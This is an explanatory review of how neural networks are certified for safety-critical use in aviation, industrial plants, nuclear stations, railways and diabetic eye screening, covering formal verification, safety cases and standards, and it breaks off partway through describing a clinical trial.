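# Neural networks in high-assurance systems: where they are deployed and what safety arguments support them

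## What high assurance requires and why neural networks do not meet it in the usual way

A high-assurance system may be used only after its makers have convinced a regulator or an independent assessor, with evidence, that dangerous failure is acceptably unlikely. Aircraft flight controls, railway signals, reactor protection systems and many medical devices are examples. For software, the evidence comes mainly from conventional verification, in which the makers write down what the software must do, then show by review, testing and sometimes mathematical proof that it does so.

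Neural networks get their behaviour from training on examples rather than from rules written by programmers. They can do things that programmers have never managed to code by hand, such as finding a pedestrian in a camera image, and are now used in hospitals, cars, drones and industrial plants. Conventional verification does not carry over to them, so anyone who wants to use one in a high-assurance system has to give the regulator some other reason to trust it.

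A safety argument is the reasoning that links evidence to the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case is that argument written down with its evidence. It usually starts from one broad claim, for example that a driverless shuttle is acceptably safe on a certain route, and splits it into narrower ones: the makers have identified the hazards, the shuttle detects people early enough to stop, and the brakes work even if the main computer fails. Each narrower claim must be supported by evidence an assessor can inspect. The claim about detecting people needs test results and a reason to think the tests resemble the route, and that reason is often weaker than the results.

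The stated use includes an operational design domain, the set of conditions (places, weather, speeds, patients) in which operators may use the system. Narrowing this domain makes the safety argument easier, since a shuttle that runs only by day on one campus needs no evidence about motorways at night. Even a narrow domain leaves a difficulty for neural networks, because people define it in words such as "daylight, dry road", while the network receives pixels. An image can fit that description completely and still look unlike anything in the training data.

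### Integrity levels and failure rates

How unlikely a failure has to be depends on the harm it would do. Safety standards therefore assign functions integrity levels, which require more rigour as the potential harm increases. Industrial plants use safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4. Carmakers use automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D, which depend on how severe the injury could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether a driver could still control it. Aviation uses development assurance levels (DAL) from E, where failure has no effect on safety, up to A, the most rigorous.

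*System Design and Analysis* (2024), published by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sorts failures of airliner systems by their effect and gives a maximum average frequency for each class. The right-hand column below adds the level of rigour that normally goes with each class.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Ceiling per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
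| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | A |

A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million hours. A catastrophic failure occurring at exactly the permitted rate would have about a 9% chance of happening in the fleet's lifetime. Regulators derived that rate from rough estimates. Accident records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with perhaps a tenth of them due to aircraft systems. Regulators divided the resulting rate of one per ten million hours among an assumed hundred catastrophic failure conditions, which allows each condition one occurrence per billion hours.

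Besides a low failure rate, the FAA requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, and designers must assume that any single element can fail, however reliable it is. A design in which one malfunctioning network could bring down an aircraft would violate that rule even if the network's error rate were very low.

Engineers can estimate failure rates for pumps and relays from statistics on how they wear out. Software does not wear out, and its failures come from mistakes in the requirements, design or code that are present from the first flight. Makers used to catch such mistakes with exhaustive tests and direct inspection, but the FAA regards exhaustive testing of complex systems as impossible or impractical. It instead accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the makers have found and corrected their errors. More of this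 work is required where failure would be worse. For aircraft software, the FAA recognises the industry standard DO-178 as one way to do it.

The makers of level A software show that they did the work level A prescribes. The regulator accepts this in place of a measured failure rate, since nobody has measured that such software fails less than once in a billion hours. If a neural network cannot go through the prescribed work, its makers have to provide a measured failure rate or some other evidence.

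### What conventional verification does

A written requirement for a simple warning function might be that a horn must sound when the landing gear is up, the flaps are in the landing position and the aircraft is below 500 feet. The requirement specifies the inputs and the output, and two people who read it will agree on whether a test has passed.

The programmer then writes a few lines of code, and the team records the link between those lines and the requirement. This tracing lets the team find requirements that have no code, which point to a missing function, as well as code that has no requirement. Such code may do something nobody asked for, so the team has to remove it or justify it.

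Testers derive their tests from the requirement, not the code. They try 499, 500 and 501 feet, with the gear up and down. While the tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they exercise, which is called structural coverage. DO-178 requires more coverage at higher levels. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. For the horn, this takes four tests, one with all three conditions true and three with a single condition false. Reviewers read the requirements, the code and the tests, and at the higher levels the reviewers are people other than the author.

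Coverage reveals code that the requirement-based tests never reach, which means that a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code should not be there. It does not show that the code is correct. This use of coverage relies on programmers' habit of writing separate pieces of behaviour as separate pieces of code.

Conventional verification has a good record. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, write that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. But "failure" here means a departure from the requirements, and conventional verification protects against wrong code far better than against wrong requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, as its designers had specified.

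### Where each step breaks down for a network

A neural network consists of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Layer i computes V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i), where V_{i−1} holds the previous layer's values, W_i the weights and B_i the constants. Training starts from arbitrary weights, compares the network's outputs with the desired outputs on many examples, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

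The first difficulty is writing the requirements. A team can write "detect every pedestrian within 50 metres", but nobody can turn that into a testable statement about the pixel values the software processes, so labelled images take the place of the missing detail. If the images include no one in a wheelchair or carrying a ladder, the effective requirement omits them, and a reviewer will not notice the omission as they would a gap in a written list.

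Developers also cannot trace a requirement to particular weights in a neural network. VGG-16, a well-known image network, has 138 million weights and constants, and none of them implements "recognise a child". Each affects many outputs, so a change made to fix one error can cause another elsewhere. Developers can still trace the program that performs the multiplications and check that the weights on board are the ones that came out of training. Both checks are worth doing, but they provide little evidence about how the network behaves.

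Structural coverage is nearly meaningless for a neural network. The program that runs the network is a short set of loops, and one ordinary image executes practically every line. The only decision in a plain ReLU network is whether each node's sum is positive (active) or negative (inactive), and a single input will normally produce some of each, so one or two tests achieve full coverage. But the network's behaviour depends on which combination of nodes is active, and a network with 300 nodes has up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Many of these can never occur, but the rest are still too many to test.

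Testing also provides less assurance for a neural network than for conventional code. In conventional code, a passed test is evidence about a whole range of inputs. If the horn sounds correctly at 300 feet, it will sound at 310, because the same comparison handles both. With a network, a slight change of input can alter the output, and in image recognition the change may be too small for a person to notice. A passed test is then evidence about only one input, unless someone can establish how the network behaves on nearby inputs, which formal proof attempts to do.

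### A formal proof: the ACAS Xu networks

The best-known attempt concerns collision avoidance. Large commercial aircraft must carry a system that warns of other aircraft and tells the pilots how to avoid them. ACAS X is designed to replace that system, and ACAS Xu is the variant for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that development of ACAS Xu had until then focused on a large lookup table that maps sensor readings to advice. The table needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes.

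Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Two other quantities, the time until vertical separation is lost and the previous advice, determine which of the 45 networks is used. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes in six hidden layers and outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

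The networks are unusually well suited to proof because their inputs are physical quantities. A person can write "the intruder is near and approaching from the left" as a set of numerical ranges and check the networks' answers against the table. The networks were an early prototype, and researchers have since used them as a standard test problem. No aircraft in service was approved on the basis of proofs about them.

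Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, checks a property by searching for an input that violates it. If the program can show that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the stated range. Without the ReLUs, the problem would consist of linear equations and inequalities, which the simplex method handles well. Trying every combination of active and inactive nodes would account for the ReLUs, but each additional node would double the work. Reluplex instead represents each node by two variables, its values before and after the ReLU, and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent with the ReLU. It repairs these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only when it has had to repair the same node five times. It also narrows the range of possible values as it runs, which settles many nodes as active or inactive without a split.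 Splitting on about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to settle the rest.

| Property | Outcome | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | Proved for 41 networks; 4 ran out of time | 110 hours in total |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, violated in 35 | 23 hours in total |
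| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours in total |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Ran out of time on the 1 network tested | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated in the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

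The last violation exposed an input on which the network disagreed with the table, and the team planned to retrain the network. Katz and colleagues also checked how far five arbitrary inputs to one network could shift before the advice changed. For three of them, shifts of up to 0.1 in any input value, on the network's own scale, made no difference. For the other two, a shift of 0.05 was enough to change the advice, so robustness at one point was little evidence of robustness at another.

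The long run times have a mathematical cause. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete. A proposed violation is easy to check, since one only has to run the input through the network. Finding one is as hard as a famous family of search problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. The proof builds a network that evaluates logical formulas. Take a clause such as "a or b or c", with 1 for true and 0 for false. One ReLU node computes it:

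y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

If all three inputs are 0, y is 0. If one or more are 1, y is exactly 1. The outputs for n such clauses, some with negated terms, can add up to n only if some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause at once. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the 3-SAT problem, which is NP-complete. A quick general method for verifying networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly. This result concerns the worst case, and practical instances can be much easier.

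### What verification tools can now handle

Neural networks have become much easier to verify. Work that took Reluplex days now takes minutes per query at most. An annual competition for verification tools has run since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. A year later, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ranked 13 tools on 30 sets. The ACAS Xu set now has 186 queries, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools settled all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

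The leading tools compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds for every node over a whole range of inputs. If the bounds on the output are tight enough, the tool has proved the property. Otherwise, it splits the problem into pieces and tries again on each. Graphics processors can handle thousands of pieces in parallel. Formal verification is no longer always intractable beyond a few thousand neurons, contrary to Levy and Perl's description. In 2026, the best tool settled 80% of 200 queries on image networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, within 100 seconds each. The proposers of the query set had removed the easiest cases.

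The networks used to test verification tools are still much smaller than the kind that drive cars. The competition's object-detection problem uses a cut-down version of the YOLO detector on images of 52 by 52 pixels. Its image-transformer problem uses two networks that were made shallow and narrow so that tools would have a chance of verifying them, and these classify only about 60% of test images correctly.

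Training a network so that its robustness can be proved lowers its accuracy, as another set of problems from Ladner and colleagues shows. The task was to sort small photographs into ten classes. One network classified 83.5% of them correctly, and for 66.0% a tool could also prove that the answer would stay the same under any change of up to 2/255 in each pixel value. With the tolerance widened to 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. That leaves about two in five photographs misclassified, which is too many for a perception system on a road, even if its answers are proved stable.

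The tools can also be wrong. In the main track, eight of the 13 returned at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result and the last-placed tool had 955, which its developer blamed partly on a late bug. Rounding is another source of error, because the theory assumes exact arithmetic. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards did not guarantee a sound answer. A regulator who accepts a proof in place of testing has to trust the program that produced it, so the organisers hope one day to require proofs that a separate checker can confirm.

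Levy and Perl prefer statistical estimates to proofs. The method they favor samples random changes to an input, fits a normal curve to the network's scores for its strongest wrong answer, and uses the curve to estimate the probability of an error. On the ACAS Xu networks it came within 1% of exact results and took under 16 minutes, while the exact count took hours. It needs no access to the weights, which is an advantage with commercial products. But Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow a normal curve. A poor fit distorts the estimate most in the far tail, which contains the very rare failures that matter for high assurance.

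### Properties and safety

Even if verification tools improved enough to prove any property that engineers could write down about a network of any size, engineers would still have to work out which properties to write down.

In the ACAS Xu study, 35 networks failed a property that seemed reasonable but was itself at fault. It required that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. The failures were later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so an aircraft already in a turn may get advice other than "clear of conflict" even when the intruder is far off. The study also had no property, among its ten, stating that aircraft following the advice will not collide. Such a property would require a model of how both aircraft move over time, which Katz and colleagues left to future work.

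The gap between the requirement and what can be formally specified is much wider for cameras. The requirement that matters is to detect every pedestrian, but no one can write that as a formula over pixels, so people write a substitute. In the cut-down YOLO problem, the property holds if the network still finds the same object in a given picture when the pixel values change slightly. A network could satisfy this for every picture in the test set and still miss a pedestrian in the next one, because the property only covers slight changes to pictures the network already gets right. Another problem in the 2026 competition concerns camera movement, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers in under a microsecond.

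Formal proof is strongest when the inputs are few and have physical meaning. Networks tend to be most useful when neither condition holds, and a proof can then support at most one narrow claim within a larger safety case.

### Arguments used in place of conventional verification

Several of the alternatives rely on a person to catch the network's errors. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew error, and lets an aircraft manufacturer assume that the crew will respond correctly to a failure if the indication is recognisable and the response does not overload them. A network that fails to detect an object typically gives no indication, so this assumption needs more support for a network than for a pump.

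In practice, makers and regulators have relied on eight kinds of argument, often several at once:

- Advisory role: a person or a conventional system decides and the network only informs, so its error does harm only if the decision follows it.
- Clinical trial: the maker measures how often the device is right on patients whose true condition doctors have established separately.
- Equivalence to an earlier device: the maker shows that the new product is as safe and effective as one already lawfully on sale.
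- Human supervision: a person watches the system as it works and takes over when it goes wrong.
- Human benchmark: the system's error or accident rate compares well with the measured rate of people doing the same task under comparable conditions.
- Limits on exposure: operators restrict where, when and how fast the system runs, so that a failure would endanger few people.
- Learning assurance: evidence shows that the developers controlled data, training and testing well enough to trust the resulting network.
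- Run-time monitor: conventional software watches the network's outputs or the system's state and takes over when a limit is reached.

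## Industrial plants, nuclear stations and railways: networks that only advise

Paulo Lisboa's *Industrial Use of Safety-Related Artificial Neural Networks* (2001) is a survey written for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Lisboa found neural networks in routine use for cancer screening and for fire detection in office blocks. He also saw potential in plant monitoring, where earlier warning of faults could prolong the life of equipment.

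A fire detector has to distinguish smoke from steam, dust and cooking fumes, and programmers find it hard to write rules for this. Conference proceedings from NIST, the US standards institute, include work on a neural network that separates fires from nuisance alarms in real time. Manufacturers can expose a finished detector to standard test fires, whatever method it uses, which gives an assessor results to inspect. But if a detector wrongly dismisses a fire, occupants get no warning unless another detector or a person raises the alarm.

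A steelworks provides a clearer case of a network that ran beside a conventional system. *Alarm Identification with SENECA*, a case study by SIENA, a European programme for promoting neural networks, describes a continuous steel-casting plant. Molten steel enters a water-cooled mould and forms a solid shell around a liquid core. If the shell tears, liquid steel leaks into the plant and causes a long shutdown. The network checks for the temperature pattern that accompanies a tear. Its developers trained it on data from 262 casting runs, which included 86 real alarms and 171 false ones from the existing algorithm.

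The plant ran both systems in parallel for several months. Both caught every rupture, and the network's alarms came up to 14 seconds earlier. The network also gave considerably fewer false alarms in operation. The case study is promotional and does not give the number of ruptures during the trial. Even if there had been 86, as in the training data, catching them all would be compatible with a miss rate as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. While the conventional alarm was also running, the plant did not depend on the network alone to detect ruptures.

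Other companies were at the trial stage. *Industrial application of neural networks* (Lennox et al., 2001) summarised a two-year investigation with 24 companies based in Britain. One application was fault detection in vitrification, which turns material into glass.

### Why the early networks stayed in advisory roles

Assessors had already begun to work out how to judge such systems. *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, by Nabney, Paven and colleagues, describes a joint project of Aston University and Lloyd's Register, a company that assesses the safety of ships and industrial equipment. They concluded that assessors can use conventional methods to certify the small program that runs a network, but have to judge its trained weights statistically. The training data become part of the product, and developers must control them as strictly as other project documents. Developers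 must also record the random numbers used in training so that someone else can repeat it.

The project tried these guidelines on Questar, an instrument that measures how deeply a patient is asleep from electrical signals in the brain. Doctors were already using it as a diagnostic aid. It analysed a night's recording in 10 seconds, while an expert needed about an hour. The developers had tested it thoroughly, with 7,200 samples and trials under clinical conditions. But they had set their performance targets only at the end of development, and had not asked doctors how much harm each kind of error would do. Questar also tended to classify unfamiliar signals as wakefulness, and had no check for them. A doctor who knows the patient may notice such an error, but this safeguard would be missing if a machine acted directly on the result. For safety-critical uses, Nabney and colleagues recommended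 monitoring how far each input lies from the training data.

Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, cited Lisboa's survey and explained that the networks in it had been restricted to advisory roles because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for anything more. Developers had mostly offered evidence of good performance on test data. A safety case for British military software also had to analyse what the software would do, and nobody could do this for a network whose behaviour was spread across its weights.

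Kurd and Kelly proposed four criteria that a safety case for a network should satisfy:

- The network computes the intended function, or a part of it whose hazards the developers have identified and controlled.
- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, so that learning something new does not spoil an answer that was previously right.
- It tolerates faulty inputs, either by rejecting them or by remaining safe when they arrive.
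- It does not produce hazardous outputs, for example because a monitor keeps them within bounds.

The second criterion is the easiest to meet, since developers can stop the network from learning once it is deployed, although it can then no longer adapt to changes in the plant. The first is much harder. Kurd and Kelly thought that observing outputs would never be enough and that developers would have to look inside the network, perhaps by building it from modules with recognisable functions. They left the detailed supporting arguments to later work, so the criteria came without a method for showing that a network met them.

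Formal proof has since provided part of the answer for small networks with physical inputs. Many networks in industrial monitoring are candidates for such proof, because their inputs are often temperatures, pressures and flows. Nabney and colleagues estimated that simple networks that classify or predict a quantity made up 70–80% of applications in process modelling, monitoring and control.

### The argument from independent protection

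Plants can avoid most of this difficulty by using a conventional protection system that stops the plant when a limit is reached, whatever the network recommends. An error by the network may then reduce production but should not kill anyone. The network doesn't need a high integrity level because the safety case depends on the protection system.

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, extend this argument from advice to control. They point to nuclear reactors, which have separate trip systems that shut them down, and to railway signals, which go to "stop" when they detect certain failures. They argue that, with such protection, a network could run the process itself, and its mistakes would affect reliability rather than safety. They are reacting to a large literature on making AI itself safe, much of which Perez-Cerrolaza et al. (2023) cover in *Artificial Intelligence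 for Safety-Critical Systems*. Winther and Fredriksen believe the constraints needed to assure a network would remove many of the benefits of using one.

Winther and Fredriksen's preferred design adds a network and a monitor to a plant that already has a control system and an independent safety function. In every control cycle, the monitor checks the plant's state and selects either the network or the existing control system to command the next cycle. If the network performs badly, the existing system takes over, ideally before the safety function has to act. The new safety case has to show that neither the network nor the monitor can interfere with the safety function. Winther and Fredriksen would even let the network keep learning in operation, which Kurd and Kelly's second criterion would permit only under tight control.

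Some plants have no independent safety function, because the control logic itself keeps them safe. The monitor then becomes part of what keeps people safe, and engineers must show that it hands control to the old logic early enough, that the old logic can then avoid an unsafe state, and that neither the network nor the monitor can make the old logic fail. Whether the design works depends on how fast the process can become dangerous. A large tank that warms over several minutes leaves time for a handover, but a fast chemical reaction may not.

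Even with independent protection, an unreliable network can make a plant more dangerous. For a protection system that is seldom called upon, the accident rate is approximately

accident rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

A demand is an occasion on which the protection system has to act. If the protection system fails on one demand in 1,000 and the control system causes a demand once in ten years, an accident will occur about once in 10,000 years. If a network takes over control and causes a demand every year, an accident will occur about once in 1,000 years, even though the protection system is as good as before. Winther and Fredriksen's monitor is meant to prevent such an increase. Its designers therefore need evidence about how often the network will cause a demand, and that evidence can become out of date if the network continues to learn.

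### What must be true for the argument to hold

The protection system has to fail independently of the network. If both rely on the same temperature sensor, a sensor stuck at a normal reading can cause the network to give wrong advice and keep the protection system from acting. A shared power supply or data connection creates a similar weakness. Separate sensors can still share a fault if they are the same type and the same technician calibrated them wrongly.

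The network must also be unable to change what the protection system does. Engineers can block electronic commands by letting data flow only from the protection system to the network, but they may overlook that people acting on the network's advice can weaken the protection even when the network has no connection to it. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a study by HSE staff, describes systems that recommend how often to maintain equipment. Suppose that an emergency valve develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average. If technicians test it every year, a fault stays hidden for about half a year, so the valve is out of action about 0.5% of the time. If they follow a network's advice to test it every four years, that rises to about 2%. On its own, the valve could have met the failure limit for SIL 2 with yearly tests,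 but with a test every four years it would meet only the limit for SIL 1.

Protection systems work only against the dangers they were designed to detect. A trip that responds to high pressure will not find a crack in a crane. If an inspection network misses the crack and no person looks again, there may be nothing else to prevent an accident. Calling the network advisory does not help in that case, because the people it advises have no other information.

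People must also remain able to act without the network. Safety analyses of process plants commonly assume that a trained operator will respond correctly to an alarm about nine times in ten. That figure may be too high for an operator who has become used to waiting for the network's advice. Respondents to the HSE study named risks including over-reliance, loss of safety-critical skills, and alert fatigue, in which frequent warnings lead people to ignore important ones. Winther and Fredriksen do not analyse the interaction between people and AI, so their argument is stronger for a plant with automatic protection than for one that depends on an operator's judgement.

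### How the standards treat AI

IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial electronic safety systems, contains very little about AI. Its part on software lists design techniques and gives a recommendation for each at every SIL. The AI entry, "artificial intelligence – fault correction", covers software that analyses faults during operation and chooses a response. The standard makes no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1 and recommends against it at SIL 2, 3 and 4. Developers who use it anyway must justify the choice to their assessor. EN 50128, long the European standard for railway software, had a similar entry and recommended against the technique from SIL 1 upwards.

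These entries were not written with today's image-recognition networks in mind, and they are not a formal ban. A network would still have trouble meeting the standard's other requirements, such as tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) describes IEC 61508 as practically forbidding AI, and argues that this keeps industry from using technology that could make it more sustainable. The obstacle is real for safety functions, but much smaller for a network that saves energy in a plant with independent protection, because the standard places its main demands on the protection.

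ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, deals with AI and functional safety directly. It grades uses by how far safety depends on the AI:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A camera network that stops a machine when a person approaches |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A network that looks for faults in the safety system's sensors |
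| B1 | Used only to develop a safety system, and can make decisions about the function under development | A tool that generates safety logic automatically |
| B2 | Used only to develop a safety system, and cannot make such decisions | A tool that suggests tests for an engineer to review |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A process controller that changes how often the trip system must act |
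| D | Outside the safety function, and separated well enough that it cannot affect it | A production forecast with no influence on the plant's operation |

To argue that a network only advises is to claim that it belongs at level D. In many plants level C would be more accurate, because a network that influences operation can change the demand rate. Level D would also be wrong for a network that only recommends a testing schedule for emergency valves, if the plant adopts that schedule.

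The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can assure Class I technology under existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but developers can identify additional methods that provide the missing evidence. For Class III, no adequate set of methods is known. A small network with a few physical inputs is more likely to reach Class II than a large image network, although the class also depends on how the network is used. TR 5469 imposes no requirements, but its successor, TS 22440, is designed to contain them, along with guidance and examples.

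### Present uses in industry

Chambers and colleagues collected 247 uses of AI in 14 sectors, 150 of them through an anonymous online survey in late 2024 and the rest through HSE staff. Respondents chose whether to take part, and the study counted all kinds of AI, so the figures do not show how common neural networks are. The team used a language model to sort the uses into broad categories, and it was right for 84% of a sample of 100. About 26% of the uses concerned safety management, 21% the control of plant or equipment and 16% the monitoring of workers. A third fitted none of the categories.

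Many of the uses are advisory in the ordinary sense. One system checks camera footage for missing protective equipment and traffic violations, and supervisors review what it flags. The respondent saw little new risk except that managers might trust the system enough to reduce their own supervision. Some companies also reported keeping parallel safety systems that don't use AI.

Other systems do more than advise. One stops a refuse lorry's bin lift from moving when a worker is in the danger zone. If no other device would stop the lift, the vision system performs a safety function and belongs at level A1. A safety certificate for such a person detector would need to cover not only faults in the camera and processor but also how often it misses people in the lighting, weather and clothing found on real streets. Another reported use sets limits on how full process vessels may be and monitors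 them for excess pressure. If operators or protection systems rely on those limits, an error in them could disable a safeguard.

The most common use was writing safety documents, at about 25% of the total. One respondent used GPT-4, a language model, and claimed an accuracy above 90%. Managers checked the documents, and the company did not use the model for high-risk operations. Other companies used language models to help with hazard studies, in which engineers work out what could go wrong and what protection they need. If a study misses a hazard, the protection system can work as specified and still have no response to it. Reviewers also find it harder to notice a missing hazard than to correct a written mistake.

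For computer-vision uses, 23.5% of the answers about the type of technology were "don't know". Chambers and colleagues suggest that buyers of complete camera systems often do not realise that these systems contain neural networks. A company that does not know this cannot make a sound advisory-role argument, because it does not know which equipment the argument has to cover.

### Nuclear stations

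Nuclear stations are well suited to advisory networks because they already have independent trip systems and their instruments produce large amounts of data. Since the early 1990s, researchers have published dozens of papers on using neural networks to diagnose faults in these stations. Most describe proposals or experiments rather than systems in service.

The clearest operational use is in planning. Blue Wave AI Labs, an American company, supplies operators of boiling-water reactors with machine-learning tools that predict how the core will behave during the next fuel cycle. One tool predicts moisture carryover, the water droplets that leave the reactor with the steam and can damage the turbine. Engineers can use this prediction when deciding how to arrange the fuel. If it is wrong, the operator may lose output or have to change its plans. Limits on the fuel's operating conditions still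 apply, and the trip system still shuts the reactor down when a measured value passes a set threshold. These protections work even if the prediction is wrong, provided that engineers do not use it to relax the limits.

The Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators published joint principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). Under these principles, the scrutiny an AI system needs depends on its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. A planning tool whose results an engineer checks ranks low on both, while a network that could delay a reactor trip would rank high and could not be justified by the argument that it only advises.

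Detailed guidance is still scarce. VTT, Finland's state research centre, intended its 2020 study of machine learning in nuclear safety as an introduction and a starting point for discussion. A report for Sweden's radiation safety authority, SSM (2025), still found a lack of guidance on which methods and data suit which applications. Operators can manage without such guidance while a network only advises, because they do not have to prove that the network is right. They would need the guidance before giving a network any part in protecting the reactor.

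### Railways

RSSB's *The use of neural networks in the rail industry*, a British research project completed in 2003, examined the strengths and weaknesses of neural networks and suggested possible railway applications. The advisory-role argument fits a network that predicts when a set of points will need repair, as long as the signalling still detects points in the wrong position and holds trains back. The argument does not apply in the same way to a network that finds obstacles on the track.

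Driverless metros have carried passengers since the 1980s without neural networks. Tunnels, fences and platform doors keep people off the track, and conventional signalling keeps trains apart. An ordinary railway line has level crossings and long stretches that people and animals can reach. The signalling generally tracks where the trains are, but it does not detect a fallen tree or a person on the rails, so the driver has to watch for them.

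A network that warned the driver of obstacles would be advisory as long as the driver kept watching the track. On a driverless train, the network would do the watching itself, and no conventional system could recognise the same obstacles as a backup. Winther and Fredriksen acknowledge that a highly capable network may be the only realistic option for some tasks, including autonomous driving. Obstacle detection on an open railway appears to be another such task.

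The task is also physically difficult because a train travelling at 160 kilometres an hour and braking at one metre per second squared needs almost a kilometre to stop. At that distance, a person occupies very few pixels in an ordinary camera image. Human drivers often cannot see an obstacle in time either, so a network might match their record and still fail to prevent many collisions. A safety case would have to establish whether matching the driver is enough.

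The German research project safe.trAIn, led by Siemens Mobility, worked on a safety case for driverless regional trains that use AI to perceive their surroundings. Its researchers listed known weaknesses of neural networks, such as training data that lack rare situations. Developers must provide evidence that they have avoided each weakness or reduced it to an acceptable level. This gives an assessor narrower claims to examine than the claim that the network detects every obstacle. The list may be incomplete, and developers still have to decide how much evidence is enough for each weakness. The project did not put a driverless train into service.

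## Diabetic eye screening: a diagnosis without a doctor, approved on a clinical trial

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. Treatment works best when doctors find the damage early, but *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of patients with diabetes follow the recommended schedule of eye examinations.

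In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which lets an ordinary clinic check for diabetic eye disease without an eye specialist. Unlike most industrial networks, whose advice people can overrule, IDx-DR makes the diagnosis itself, and no clinician reads the images. It was the first autonomous diagnostic system the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine. It is now in service as LumineticsCore, and its maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

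### From camera to result

A clinic staff member photographs each eye twice with one model of camera, the Topcon NW400. One picture is centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the macula, the area of sharpest vision. A program on the clinic's computer sends the four pictures to a server.

An image-quality algorithm first checks that the pictures show the right parts of the retina and that focus, colour and exposure are adequate. If the pictures fail, the operator finds out within seconds and retakes them. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with drops and can try three more times. A patient whose pictures still fail gets no diagnosis and should see an eye specialist. In the trial, 10 of these 33 patients had disease that needed referral, so treating a failed test as a negative result would have been dangerous.

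The diagnostic algorithm has separate detectors for the lesions that doctors look for: microaneurysms (tiny bulges in vessel walls), haemorrhages and exudates (fatty deposits from leaking vessels). Most of the detectors are convolutional neural networks, which scan an image for patterns they have learned, but the microaneurysm detector uses an older technique based on a bank of image features. The developers trained the networks on more than a million small patches of retinal images. Another machine-learning algorithm then combines the detectors' outputs into a single result for the patient. The patient is either referred to an eye specialist for more than mild retinopathy or given a negative result and advised to screen again in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

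This is close to the modular design that Kurd and Kelly had suggested for safety-related networks. An assessor can test whether the haemorrhage detector finds haemorrhages, which is a narrower test than whether the whole system recognises disease. But the final step learns from examples how to weigh the lesions. Nobody can derive its error rate from the design, so the FDA relied on a clinical trial to establish it.

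### The pivotal trial

Two measures describe the accuracy of a diagnostic test:

sensitivity = patients with the disease whom the test detects ÷ all patients with the disease

specificity = patients without the disease whom the test clears ÷ all patients without the disease

A test can achieve perfect sensitivity by calling everyone ill, so neither figure means much without the other.

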